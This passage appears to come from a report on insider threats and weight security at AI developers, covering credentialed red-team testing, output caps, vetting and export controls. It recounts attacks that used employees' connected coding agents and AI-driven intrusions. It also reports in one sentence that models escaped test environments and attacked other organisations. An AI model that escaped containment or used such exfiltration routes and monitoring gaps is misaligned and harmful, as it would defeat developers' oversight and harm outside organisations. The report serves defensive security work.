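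OpenAI's handling of its code has drawn more criticism. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters, in a report AsiaOne published in November 2026, that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, or "monorepo". They said anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a messaging service.

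OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all of its code, critical details of its models or the model weights. Both accounts could be true, because weights can be well protected while a large shared repository still exposes useful algorithmic secrets. OpenAI's phrase "much of" also leaves open how much of the most sensitive work remains in the shared code.

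An employee's AI agents can extend what that employee's account can reach. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, reports that the security start-up Hacktron started from a bug in OpenAI's community forum and reached the company's internal monorepo in less than 72 hours. The researchers combined two vulnerabilities to take over employees' ChatGPT accounts. One employee had connected OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to the monorepo, which let the researchers propose a harmless code change. They stopped without reading the source code, so they did not establish how much they could have taken. An insider already has such an account and does not need the two vulnerabilities. When developers group staff by the access they need, they should count everything an employee's AI agents can read as part of that employee's access.

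### The cost to research speed

Some popular software for debugging models and for interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, cannot run under these rules because, as RAND notes, it needs full access to the weights. The developer has to rebuild such tools, move the researchers into an isolated room or make an exception. Security reviews of sensitive actions can also cause significant delays. In a weight enclave, a researcher may have to wait for testing and a signature before trying a small variation.

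The limits could also affect training. Each enclave that Thiergart and colleagues propose must fit inside one facility, and the developer must not connect enclaves directly over a network. It would have to move large amounts of data between them on encrypted storage devices. Training one model across several distant data centres might be impossible, or might require a very different method, such as physically carrying updates between sites once a day. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question.

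RAND's experts argued heatedly about output caps. Some thought caps would prevent theft without seriously hindering legitimate work, while others expected severe harm to that work for little protection. The most controversial measures were those at SL4 and SL5 that would greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Some other controls are less disruptive. Anthropic said that extra reviews of important code had not significantly slowed its engineers, partly because its own AI model helped to review routine changes. This was the company's judgement of its own programme, and it covered code review, not bandwidth limits.

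Competition makes developers less willing to accept delays. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company that invests heavily in security falls behind if its rivals do not. It also bears only part of the harm if someone steals its model, so it has too little reason to pay for protection. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI employees were already raising security concerns before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and some took them to top executives and the board. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

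The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes a similar conflict over model testing. Two employees emailed executives to warn that security was inadequate, and executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to keep the releases on time. OpenAI's models later escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. This dispute was about containing AI systems rather than employees, but the same deadlines would affect a decision to restrict researchers' access.

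OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed the programme was working. One person familiar with the matter said that in August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure. If that is right, the company has given up a good deal of other engineering work to catch up on security. Building the controls earlier, when the codebase was smaller and there were fewer staff, would probably have taken less work.

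### Ideas and other small secrets

Output caps do very little to protect algorithmic secrets, because the secrets are small. A method that takes 50,000 lines of code, at 40 characters a line, fills about 2 MB, or 0.2 per cent of a 1 GB monthly quota. The isolated room also fails to protect them, since a researcher can leave and still remember the idea behind an experiment.

A thief could also collect a model's answers and use them to train an imitation of it, a technique called distillation. A quota of 1 GB a month would allow about 250 million tokens of text. RAND's SL3 measures therefore include monitoring for patterns of questions that suggest someone is collecting answers for distillation.

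Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation to protect algorithmic secrets, dividing information, people and systems so that fewer employees know a complete method. They introduce it at the second of their five levels and make it stricter at each level above. A developer might, for instance, let the people who prepare training data see their own part of a recipe but not the model design.

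Compartmentalisation interferes with daily work more than limits on weights do, because researchers use ideas in almost every conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include isolated facilities for separate projects and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication at their two highest levels. Teams that cannot discuss their methods are likely to repeat each other's experiments and miss mistakes that an outsider would spot. A developer may reasonably protect its weights at a higher level than its ideas, and accept that a departing researcher will take some ideas along.

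## Testing the limits with employee credentials

Access limits that seem well designed can still fail because of a forgotten permission, a misconfigured server or approvers who grant requests without reading them. A developer can look for these failures through credentialed testing, in which a red team uses an employee's access.

Many security tests start outside the company. If the testers cannot break in, the developer learns that its outer defences withstood that team, but little about the threat from employees, who are already behind those defences.

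In January 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tested the security of a large healthcare organisation, first from outside its network and then from inside. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* reports that the team found no easy way in during the first week. Twelve people typed their passwords into the team's fake login page, but the team could not use those passwords, partly because the organisation required a second proof of identity for cloud accounts. In the second week, the team started with a connection to the internal network but no valid account, which is less access than an employee would have. Weak passwords and badly configured services still let it take control of the organisation's domain, the central system that manages accounts and permissions, by four separate routes, and reach sensitive information by a fifth.

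A red team with an employee's account doesn't have to get past the login, so it can concentrate on testing what the account can reach. With a company laptop, the team can also test whether the laptop's security software detects its activity. It is harder to give the team an employee's knowledge, such as where files are, what projects are called and which approvals are a formality. An engineer who does the job can brief the team on these things so that it doesn't spend much of the exercise finding them out.

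### What RAND requires at SL3

SL2 is the first level at which RAND asks for outside testing. An accredited firm has to review the system and try to break into it before the developer considers it secure. At SL3, RAND asks for a well-funded, elite outside team. The team receives employee credentials, sees the system's design and code, and can have any other access or information that would let it test a different part of the system. RAND wants the team to pay special attention to the interface to the weights and how it checks who is using it. The developer's own security staff also test the system continuously, and the physical security of the buildings has to be tested too.

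Showing the team the code makes the test more realistic, because a red team may have only weeks to learn a system that an insider can study for years. RAND advises developers at this level to assume that an attacker may have spent more time studying the system than the people who built it.

The red team also creates an insider risk. During the exercise, people from another company have an employee's access, the code and a growing list of weaknesses. The developer should vet them at least as carefully as employees with the same access, and record what they do.

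### Commissioning the exercise

A manager first has to decide which employees the team will imitate. Testing with one generic employee account would miss most of the differences between jobs. The table lists six suggested roles.

| Role | What the team receives | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who only questions the model | An ordinary research account | Whether old permissions or shared code lead closer to the weights |
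| Researcher who runs code on the weights | Access with capped output | Whether the cap holds when several accounts use it at once |
| Engineer who maintains the machines | Administrator rights on some servers | Whether these rights bypass the researchers' interface |
| Contractor or partner | The outside company's usual connection | Whether the connection reaches more than the contract requires |
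| Employee who has resigned | An ordinary account with an end date | Whether anyone reviews recent transfers, and whether access ends on time |
| Employee who uses AI agents | An account with the usual agents connected | What the agents can find that a person would take months to find |

The developer can create new accounts for the team, but a new account lacks the leftover permissions that a long-serving employee may have collected. Copying the permissions of several real employees makes the test more realistic. Some monitoring software compares people with their own past behaviour, so the team may also need to do a few weeks of ordinary work on each account before the test begins.

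The team should try to extract a harmless marker file instead of the real weights. The developer can fill the file with random numbers and give it the same location, encryption and permissions as the weights. It should also be as large as the weights, since copying out a small file might not trigger an alarm that copying out a terabyte would. The team should send it only to a machine that the developer controls. For algorithmic secrets, a short invented research note can serve as a second marker. The team needs to prove only that someone in the role being tested could open the note, not that they could memorise it.

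The staff who watch for intrusions should not know about the exercise in advance, because it measures their response. An executive has to authorise it, a lawyer should check it, and someone senior in security needs the red team's daily log. Without that log, staff might accuse an innocent colleague or dismiss a real theft as part of the test. CISA (2024) describes a test of a US federal civilian agency in which its red team worked covertly at first and later openly with the defenders. CISA separated its own actions from other events, so it could point out unexpected network behaviour that might have come from a real intruder.

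Safety rules should cover at least the following:

- The team does not open real weights, customers' conversations or employees' personal files. If it can reach them, it records that fact and stops.
- It does not disrupt training runs or public services.
- A named person can halt the exercise at any hour.
- The team removes every account, tool and copy of the marker at the end, and someone else checks that it has.

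The last rule matters because leftover tools can let intruders in. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), from WaterISAC, an information-sharing group for water utilities, describes a test of a critical infrastructure organisation that CISA reported in 2024. The red team got in through a remote-access tool that another company had left behind after its own security assessment.

### Measuring routes, speed and detection

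The simplest measure is the number of routes by which the team reached the marker or got it out. The developer should also record what access each route required. Closing a route open to every researcher is far more urgent than closing one that needs an administrator's account and physical entry to a data centre.

Time to detection means little unless the developer compares it with the time a theft would take. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, an employee could copy out a 1 TB model file in about two and a quarter hours, so an alarm the next morning would come too late. Under RAND's example cap of 400 kilobytes an hour, an alarm that took 30 days would come after only 288 MB had left, about 0.3 per cent of the 100 GB that a cautious developer would treat as the useful size of such a model.

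The share of actions that the company noticed depends heavily on what counts as noticing. In an invented example, the team takes 40 actions that should attract attention. The company's systems record 36 and raise alerts for 12. Staff investigate five and stop two. A manager could describe this as 90 per cent coverage or as a 5 per cent success rate. A developer should report all four figures, because a recorded action can go unexamined. Google had records of Linwei Ding's uploads for nineteen months before anyone examined them.

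Small samples also leave a good deal of doubt. If staff notice all 20 test actions, they could still miss as many as 14 per cent of such actions in the long run, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level (0.86²⁰ is about 0.05). Even this calculation assumes that the 20 actions resemble what a real thief would do.

### Repair and retest

Each route the red team finds needs an owner with a deadline and the authority to fix it. The fix should also address the cause. If the red team used an old permission, for example, deleting only that one leaves the other outdated permissions in place. After the fix, the red team should retry the route and try others that depend on the same weakness.

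In its test of the federal agency, CISA found that bureaucratic processes and decentralised teams had hindered the defenders. The agency also collected and analysed its logs poorly, and it relied too much on recognising known attack methods. This reliance is an even greater weakness against insiders, who can use their normal work tools and accounts. CISA helped the agency work out why its alerts had failed and proposed new ones based on suspicious behaviour rather than particular tools.

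The final report on an exercise is a guide to stealing the weights, so the developer should restrict who can read it. Engineers can receive only the findings they have to fix.

### Results of CISA's tests

CISA's published tests suggest that organisations with good security can still fail to notice someone inside. In one test, a red team gained lasting access to the network of a large critical infrastructure organisation with a "mature cyber posture" (CISA, 2023). The team moved between geographically separate sites and reached systems next to the organisation's most sensitive ones. The organisation detected none of this, even when the team tried to provoke a response. A request for a second proof of identity kept the team out of one sensitive system. The team had a workable plan for getting into another but ran out of time.

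In August 2026, CISA published the results of two simultaneous red-team tests that used nearly identical methods. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) identifies one organisation as part of the government services and facilities sector and the other as a water and wastewater utility. At the government organisation, the red team took full control of the domain. The organisation did not know this until CISA told it, according to Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*. Its security staff had received alerts but largely let the attack continue, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*.

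The water utility's staff stopped the first intrusion within minutes. CISA then continued from "assumed breach", meaning the testers started with access inside the network, as though an earlier attack had succeeded. They took full control there too, and reached sensitive business systems and cloud resources, although Executive Gov reports that the utility's staff caught some of this later activity. If CISA had ended the test after the first intrusion was blocked, the utility could have concluded that its defences worked.

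These results do not give a failure rate for AI developers. The organisations in the 2026 tests had asked to be tested, and CISA publishes only some of its work. The tests also targeted conventional business networks. A developer that keeps its weights on a separately managed, isolated network might lose control of its office accounts without losing the weights. But it should confirm this by giving a red team access to those accounts and seeing how far the team can get.

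### Testing each layer alone

At SL3, RAND requires two independent security layers, each of which should keep the weights safe even if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. Testers examine each layer separately, and RAND counts the failure of any one layer as a failure of the whole system's security.

An end-to-end test cannot meet this requirement. If the first layer stops the red team, nobody learns whether the next layer would have stopped it too, as CISA's results at the water utility illustrate. The developer therefore has to start the team behind the working layer or switch that layer off in a copy of the system.

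Suppose a developer relies on a hardware cap on output and on reviewed functions that limit how researchers can query the weights. To test the cap, the developer gives the team full control of a machine that holds the marker file and measures how much data the team can send out. To test the functions, it ignores the cap and checks whether the team can reconstruct any of the marker from the functions' outputs. If the team succeeds in either test, the developer counts the system as having failed, even though a thief would have to get past both layers.

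Two layers of security protect much less if they share a weakness. If each fails in 10 per cent of serious attempts, independently of the other, a thief beats both in 1 per cent. If the thief also obtains an administrator's account that controls both layers in 5 per cent of attempts, the overall chance of success rises to about 6 per cent (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1²). Red teams should look for such shared weaknesses, including shared passwords, a single cloud account or one engineer who maintains both layers.

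### Automated attempts to get out

A change to a network's settings can make it insecure after it has passed a test. At SL4, RAND therefore recommends placing software inside the protected zone that continually tries to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet. Some security specialists call this "blue-dye testing". The software does not need to access the weights, because an unauthorised connection is a sign that the isolation has failed.

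Frequent automated checks find holes sooner. If a developer tests once a year and a hole opens at a random time, the hole will stay open for six months on average before the next test. With an hourly check, the average is half an hour, provided the software tries that route. The software would miss an employee who carries out a storage device, for example. At SL4, RAND adds manual attempts, in which people start from the server that holds the weights and search for more creative ways out.

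If no message arrives, either the limits held or the testing software is broken. A developer can check the software by occasionally opening a known route in a separate test network and confirming that the message gets through. An SL4 system also has a few approved connections to the outside, such as the one that delivers the model's answers. These need a different test to check that their combined output stays below the cap.

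### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

In a widely reported test in 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, started from outside Anthropic and searched for weaknesses under the company's bug-bounty programme, which rewards researchers who find them. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports Cathedral's claim that its AI agents exploited flaws in other companies' business software and took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic said that the researchers had already spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12 hours leave out part of the effort.

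Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which contained business contacts and some basic user account records. It said the researchers had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported that Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity, though it is unclear how much, before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day (凤凰网, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*, 2026).

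Cathedral's draft report described a serious gap between new methods of attack and the defences around important American technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken the programme's rules and failed to disclose everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Both companies have an interest in their own accounts, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the Washington Post. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, though he called the risk from connected outside software common and difficult, 凤凰网 reports.

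Neither account describes Cathedral reaching the weights, and the exercise did not test what an Anthropic researcher could copy. It is still relevant to insider risk because records of salaries, job offers and private messages could help someone recruiting insiders choose whom to approach and what to offer. The discussions of advanced AI models in the Slack messages might also contain algorithmic secrets.

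The dispute over what Cathedral opened also shows why a commissioned test needs an agreed target and a complete log. With both, the developer can compare the red team's record with its own instead of relying on either side's memory.

### Collusion, bribery and patience

If the team fails to get the marker out, that result applies only to the roles it imitated, the time it had and the system as it was that month. The result is most informative about the risk from a single dishonest employee. If a capable team with a researcher's full access fails, a bribed researcher with the same access will probably struggle too, at least without help.

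The developer can test for collusion up to a point by giving the team two accounts, one to make requests and one to approve them. This shows what two accomplices could take, but not how hard it would be for an insider to recruit the second. A real insider might exploit a friendship, a manager's authority or a colleague's debts. RAND warns that extra investment against one kind of attack does not make up for gaps against another, and gives human intelligence operations as an example.

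Patient insiders are hard to imitate in an exercise of a few weeks because they can wait for a promotion, collect permissions from several projects and take amounts of data too small to look unusual. A developer can feed a year of invented transfers into its monitoring software to test whether it detects the pattern. It can also give the testing team all the permissions an employee might gather over several promotions. Neither method reproduces the trust that a colleague builds over five years.

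This kind of test would miss almost all leaks that happen through conversation or, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add, through a glimpse of a screen, because no marker file would leave the network.

Testing with employee credentials also cannot identify who would steal, because the red team would find the same routes whether every employee was honest or several were already taking bribes.

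## Vetting people before they get access

Vetting means checking a person's identity, record, finances and contacts before deciding whether to give them access. The checks are slow and intrusive, so it makes sense to concentrate them on the jobs where a dishonest employee could do the most harm.

### Grading the post first

The US government decides how sensitive a national security position is before it investigates the person who will fill it. Under eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*, agency heads assign each position to one of three levels based on how much damage its holder could do. The lowest level covers positions whose holders could cause significant or serious damage. The level determines how deep the investigation goes.

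Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard for AI developers assigns every job one of five "sensitivity levels", SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to protected models and to the systems that security depends on. SenL-1 is for ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for the custodians of the model weights. The developer reviews each job's level every year and whenever its duties change.

| Level | Vetting | What the employee agrees to |
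|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and background checks | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same form, with deeper checks | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the candidate and referees | Also to follow two-person rules and give notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Form, interviews and the deepest checks | Also to follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

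The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the questionnaire for US security clearance applicants. The government form covers past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign travel, debts, drug use and criminal record. A developer would check the answers against whatever sources a private company may lawfully use and repeat the screening every 13 to 18 months. Anyone who starts work before the checks finish would get provisional access under extra controls.

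Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which deals mainly with foreign staff, proposes a lighter scheme. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists of restricted people. Employees who query unreleased models or run tests for dangerous capabilities would also face a review of their foreign ties. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would be vetted most rigorously.

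The lighter scheme seems better for junior posts. Completed disclosure forms are valuable to a foreign intelligence service because they list an employee's debts, relatives and past troubles. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A developer that collects the full form from every sales assistant creates a similar, smaller target and gains little security.

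### Judging what the checks find

A check may turn up an unpaid debt or a brother in a foreign army, and somebody then has to decide whether it matters. US agencies use the adjudicative guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), which took effect in 2017. It has 13 headings:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- sexual behaviour, personal conduct and criminal conduct
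- finances, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions
- handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology

Under each heading, the directive explains the concern, then lists facts that could disqualify someone and facts that could reduce the concern. Debt can disqualify an applicant, for example, because a person short of money may be easier to bribe. It is less of a concern if it came from something like illness or divorce and the applicant is repaying it responsibly.

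The adjudicator then considers the "whole person", including how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the applicant was and whether someone could use it to pressure them. A secret affair may therefore matter more than one the applicant's family knows about. SEAD-4 requires the adjudicator to resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security by refusing access.

A private developer can adapt this method, as Just Security recommends for the most sensitive posts, but it cannot copy all 13 headings because employment law restricts what it may ask about health, drug use and politics. The list of mitigating facts is probably the most useful part, because it makes it harder for a cautious manager to reject everyone with a complicated personal history.

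### Three posts at one developer

Suppose a developer is filling three posts. The grades below follow one reasonable reading of the SL5 tiers and use the lighter checks for the junior post.

| | Sales analyst | Evaluation researcher | Weights engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Released models and customer accounts | An unreleased model with its safeguards off | Can copy the weights if a second person approves |
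| Worst likely harm | Leaks customer data | Takes dangerous answers or describes new methods to a rival | Helps an accomplice steal the model |
| Grade | SenL-1 | SenL-3 | SenL-5 |
| Checks | Identity, past jobs, criminal record, restricted-party lists | Also finances, outside work and foreign contacts | Also interviews with the candidate and referees |

Job titles can mislead whoever grades the posts. An executive's assistant may have no access to any model but know where every confidential meeting takes place, and the recorder found at OpenAI shows why somebody might want that information. The developer should grade the post by what the assistant can reach.

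Suppose the best candidate for the engineering post owes $60,000 from a failed start-up, and her mother lives in a country whose government threatens the relatives of people abroad. She disclosed both. The debt is a modest concern, because its cause is clear and she has kept to a repayment plan for two years. The risk from her mother's situation is harder to reduce, because the candidate's honesty doesn't stop anyone from threatening her mother.

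The developer could hire her as an evaluation researcher and reconsider her for the custodian's post later. It could also change the post so that she maintains the system but cannot ask for copies of the weights. Either would be better than giving her full access or rejecting her. The developer should also ask every candidate for the post the same questions about relatives, including those born nearby. It should take legal advice before relying on the answers, because a refusal based on where someone's family lives could lead to a discrimination claim.

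Candidates choose referees who will speak well of them, so an interviewer should ask each referee for the names of other people who worked with the candidate. Asking specific questions, such as whether the candidate ever kept files from a former employer, is more useful than asking whether the candidate is trustworthy.

### Applicants with false identities

A background check doesn't vet an applicant who is using someone else's identity. In July 2024, the American security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean worker as a software engineer for its internal AI team. He had used a stolen American identity and a photograph altered with AI. He passed four video interviews, and the background check came back clear because the identity belonged to a real person. KnowBe4 noticed when his company laptop began loading malware, and it isolated the machine within about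 half an hour. He had only the limited access given to new employees, and the company said it lost no data.

In July 2025, Christina Chapman of Arizona was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison for a scheme in which she kept company laptops in her home so that North Korean workers abroad would seem to be in the United States. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million. Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, wrote in December 2025 that the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024.

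Most of these workers seem to want salaries, but some also take data. In June 2025, the Justice Department described a scheme in which a conspirator abroad opened files belonging to a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. The files included technical data under military export controls.

An in-person meeting defeats most of these methods. A developer can examine original identity documents at an office, compare the applicant's face with the one in the interviews, and hand over the laptop there instead of posting it. It can also look up a referee's telephone number independently, because the number the applicant gives may belong to an accomplice. These steps add little burden when the job is already on site, as jobs with access to the weights usually would be. They would not expose a planted candidate who applies under their own name with a genuine degree and work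 history, and a well-resourced intelligence service would probably send someone like that.

### What a private employer may not do or learn

A government investigator can consult police and intelligence files that a company cannot see. Lying on the government's form is also a federal crime, while an applicant who lies on a company's copy of it would usually lose only the job. Several American laws limit how a company can use the information it gets.

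The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an employer pays an outside agency for a background report. The employer must tell the applicant about the report in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must give them a copy so they can point out errors. These rules are sensible protection against mistaken identity, but they also let a planted candidate see what the employer has found.

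Many leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) also applies. It covers reports on a person's character, reputation and way of life. The employer must describe the nature and scope of the inquiry, obtain written authorisation and let the applicant ask for a copy of the report. Agencies generally may not report convictions more than seven years old. According to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a non-partisan organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. His reason was that a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

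Other laws restrict particular questions:

- **Criminal record.** California employers generally may not ask about convictions until they have made a conditional offer. They then have to consider the individual case before withdrawing it. They may not use most arrests that did not lead to a conviction.
- **Credit.** California bans credit checks for most jobs but allows them for some, including those with access to trade secrets, so a developer could probably check a weights engineer.
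- **Health.** Federal disability law bars medical questions before a conditional offer, so a private form cannot simply copy the government's section on mental health.
- **Social media.** Californian employers may read public posts but may not ask applicants for access to their personal accounts.
- **Polygraphs.** Federal law keeps most private employers from using them on applicants.

California's main privacy law also gives applicants rights over the data a large company holds on them, and Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans. Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring in these two states as an open question. They also have no settled answer on how to screen non-US citizens or staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. For example, a criminal-record search in California shows little about someone who arrived from Shanghai or London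 last year.

Discrimination law limits what the developer can do about that gap. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers from rejecting people because of their national origin. Immigration law forbids discrimination by citizenship status against US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. Both laws make exceptions for government requirements, such as a citizenship rule in a defence contract, but a developer's own tier system would probably not qualify for them.

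Some employers have broken these rules while trying to obey export controls. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay a $365,000 penalty after the Justice Department found it had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents as part of its export checks. An employer can avoid this by verifying everyone's right to work in the usual way and assessing export status separately.

### Help from the government

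Thiergart and colleagues say their five tiers are as close as private companies can feasibly get to government clearances. They doubt that this is strong enough, and list the question among their most important unanswered ones. Developers may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legislation. The two-person rule is partly a response to the weakness of private vetting.

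A company cannot get security clearances for its staff on its own. RAND explains that a government agency has to sponsor the applicant, whose official duties must require access to classified information. Model weights are private property and usually unclassified, so working on them does not normally qualify an employee for one.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days, until early October, to develop security partnerships with willing AI companies. The help may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence and running joint red-team exercises.

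This arrangement would let the government keep its evidence secret and give the developer only a recommendation about access. Just Security suggests that this would ease the conflict with ICRAA, and that Congress could also override the state's procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI posts. However, an innocent applicant might lose a job because of a mistaken file and never find out what was in it. A developer that uses such recommendations should ask for a way to have them reviewed.

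The memorandum makes participation voluntary, does not guarantee any company help with vetting, and depends on available funds. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the federal government should treat the security of these companies as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions. Nevo has also proposed a national programme to reach SL5 that includes personnel security.

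### Deemed exports and technology control plans

Nationality matters in vetting partly because of export law, which applies even to employees nobody suspects. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. If an engineer from India on a work visa reads a controlled design in San Francisco, the company may need a licence to export it to India. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum do not count as foreign persons under the rule, so showing the same design to a Chinese citizen with a green card is not a deemed export.

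Defence contractors and chip manufacturers have for decades used technology control plans to comply with this rule. These plans are written procedures that set out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in these plans: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

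A chip manufacturer can identify its controlled drawings and lock them away, but a powerful internal model at an AI developer may generate controlled information in answer to a question. Someone testing whether a model can help make a chemical weapon might receive such information without opening a file. A normal file-access log would miss this, so Just Security recommends logging employees' questions to internal models and the models' answers.

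Some posts will still need licences. Exceptions let companies share certain technology with nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers China. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, and the company must keep that employee away from the controlled work while it waits. Military technology falls under separate rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the government's policy is to refuse ITAR licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security suggests keeping them out of work designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model, but still giving them access to models in general.

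### The June 2026 letter

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use the company's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it turned both models off for all users. An earlier article in Just Security called the breadth of the order unprecedented.

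Officials were worried that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. The government had not accused any foreign employee of misconduct. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the safeguards' weaknesses (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that the reported bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws without a bypass.

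Lawyers also questioned the order's basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. One of the powers cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

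A second letter, on 26 June, exempted selected partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the controls, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June, the department withdrew the requirement for both models, "including deemed export or deemed reexport", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic said it would give federal authorities models to test before release.

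The withdrawal applied to those two models and left open whether the department would do the same with another. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, noted in October that the administration had still not published its framework for advanced AI. A developer should therefore know each employee's export status and be able to switch off one person's access to one model, because otherwise a similar letter could again stop everyone's work.

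### Excluding nationalities or judging conduct

Some American officials floated barring foreign employees from frontier models before the industry objected, according to reporting by The Information that Just Security cites. Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks have demanded answers about employees with ties to China, according to AInauten's *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*.

There is a serious argument for excluding Chinese nationals. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires citizens to assist state intelligence work, and the government can threaten relatives still living there. An American company also has little chance of verifying someone's record in China or noticing pressure on their family. A rule based on nationality takes little effort to apply and does not require judging anyone's character.

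Figures on birthplace give this argument some support. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), identified 1,485 people who committed espionage or related crimes in the United States from 1990 to 2019. About 60 per cent were born abroad, while immigrants made up 8 to 14 per cent of the population over that period. The rate among immigrants was therefore around ten times the rate among people born in the country.

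Those counts partly reflect whom investigators were looking for. In *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), Andrew Kim used names to estimate the ethnicity of defendants charged under the Economic Espionage Act. People with Chinese names made up 17 per cent of defendants before 2009 and 52 per cent afterwards. About one in five defendants with Asian names was never found guilty of spying or another serious crime, roughly twice the rate for those with Western names.

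Even a tenfold difference is a poor guide to individuals when the offence is so rare. Nowrasteh's figures work out at about 30 foreign-born offenders a year among an average of over 30 million immigrants, or roughly one per million a year. If the true rate at an AI developer were a hundred times higher, because most spies escape detection and the target is attractive, dismissing 500 foreign-born researchers would prevent one case every 20 years on average. The hundredfold multiplier is invented, and one theft of a frontier model could be disastrous, but the same effort spent on limiting access would also protect against everyone else.

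Exclusion would also remove a large part of the workforce. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that about 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Another study cited by Just Security found that 38 per cent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Some of these researchers are now US citizens, so a citizenship rule would not affect them, but those it drove out could take their knowledge to a Chinese competitor.

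A citizenship rule would also miss many spies. Katherine Herbig's study for the US Defense Department, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), found that roughly two thirds of Americans who had spied since 1990 were citizens by birth. Most of the others had become citizens later, so they would have met the rule too. Foreign intelligence services can recruit people of any nationality.

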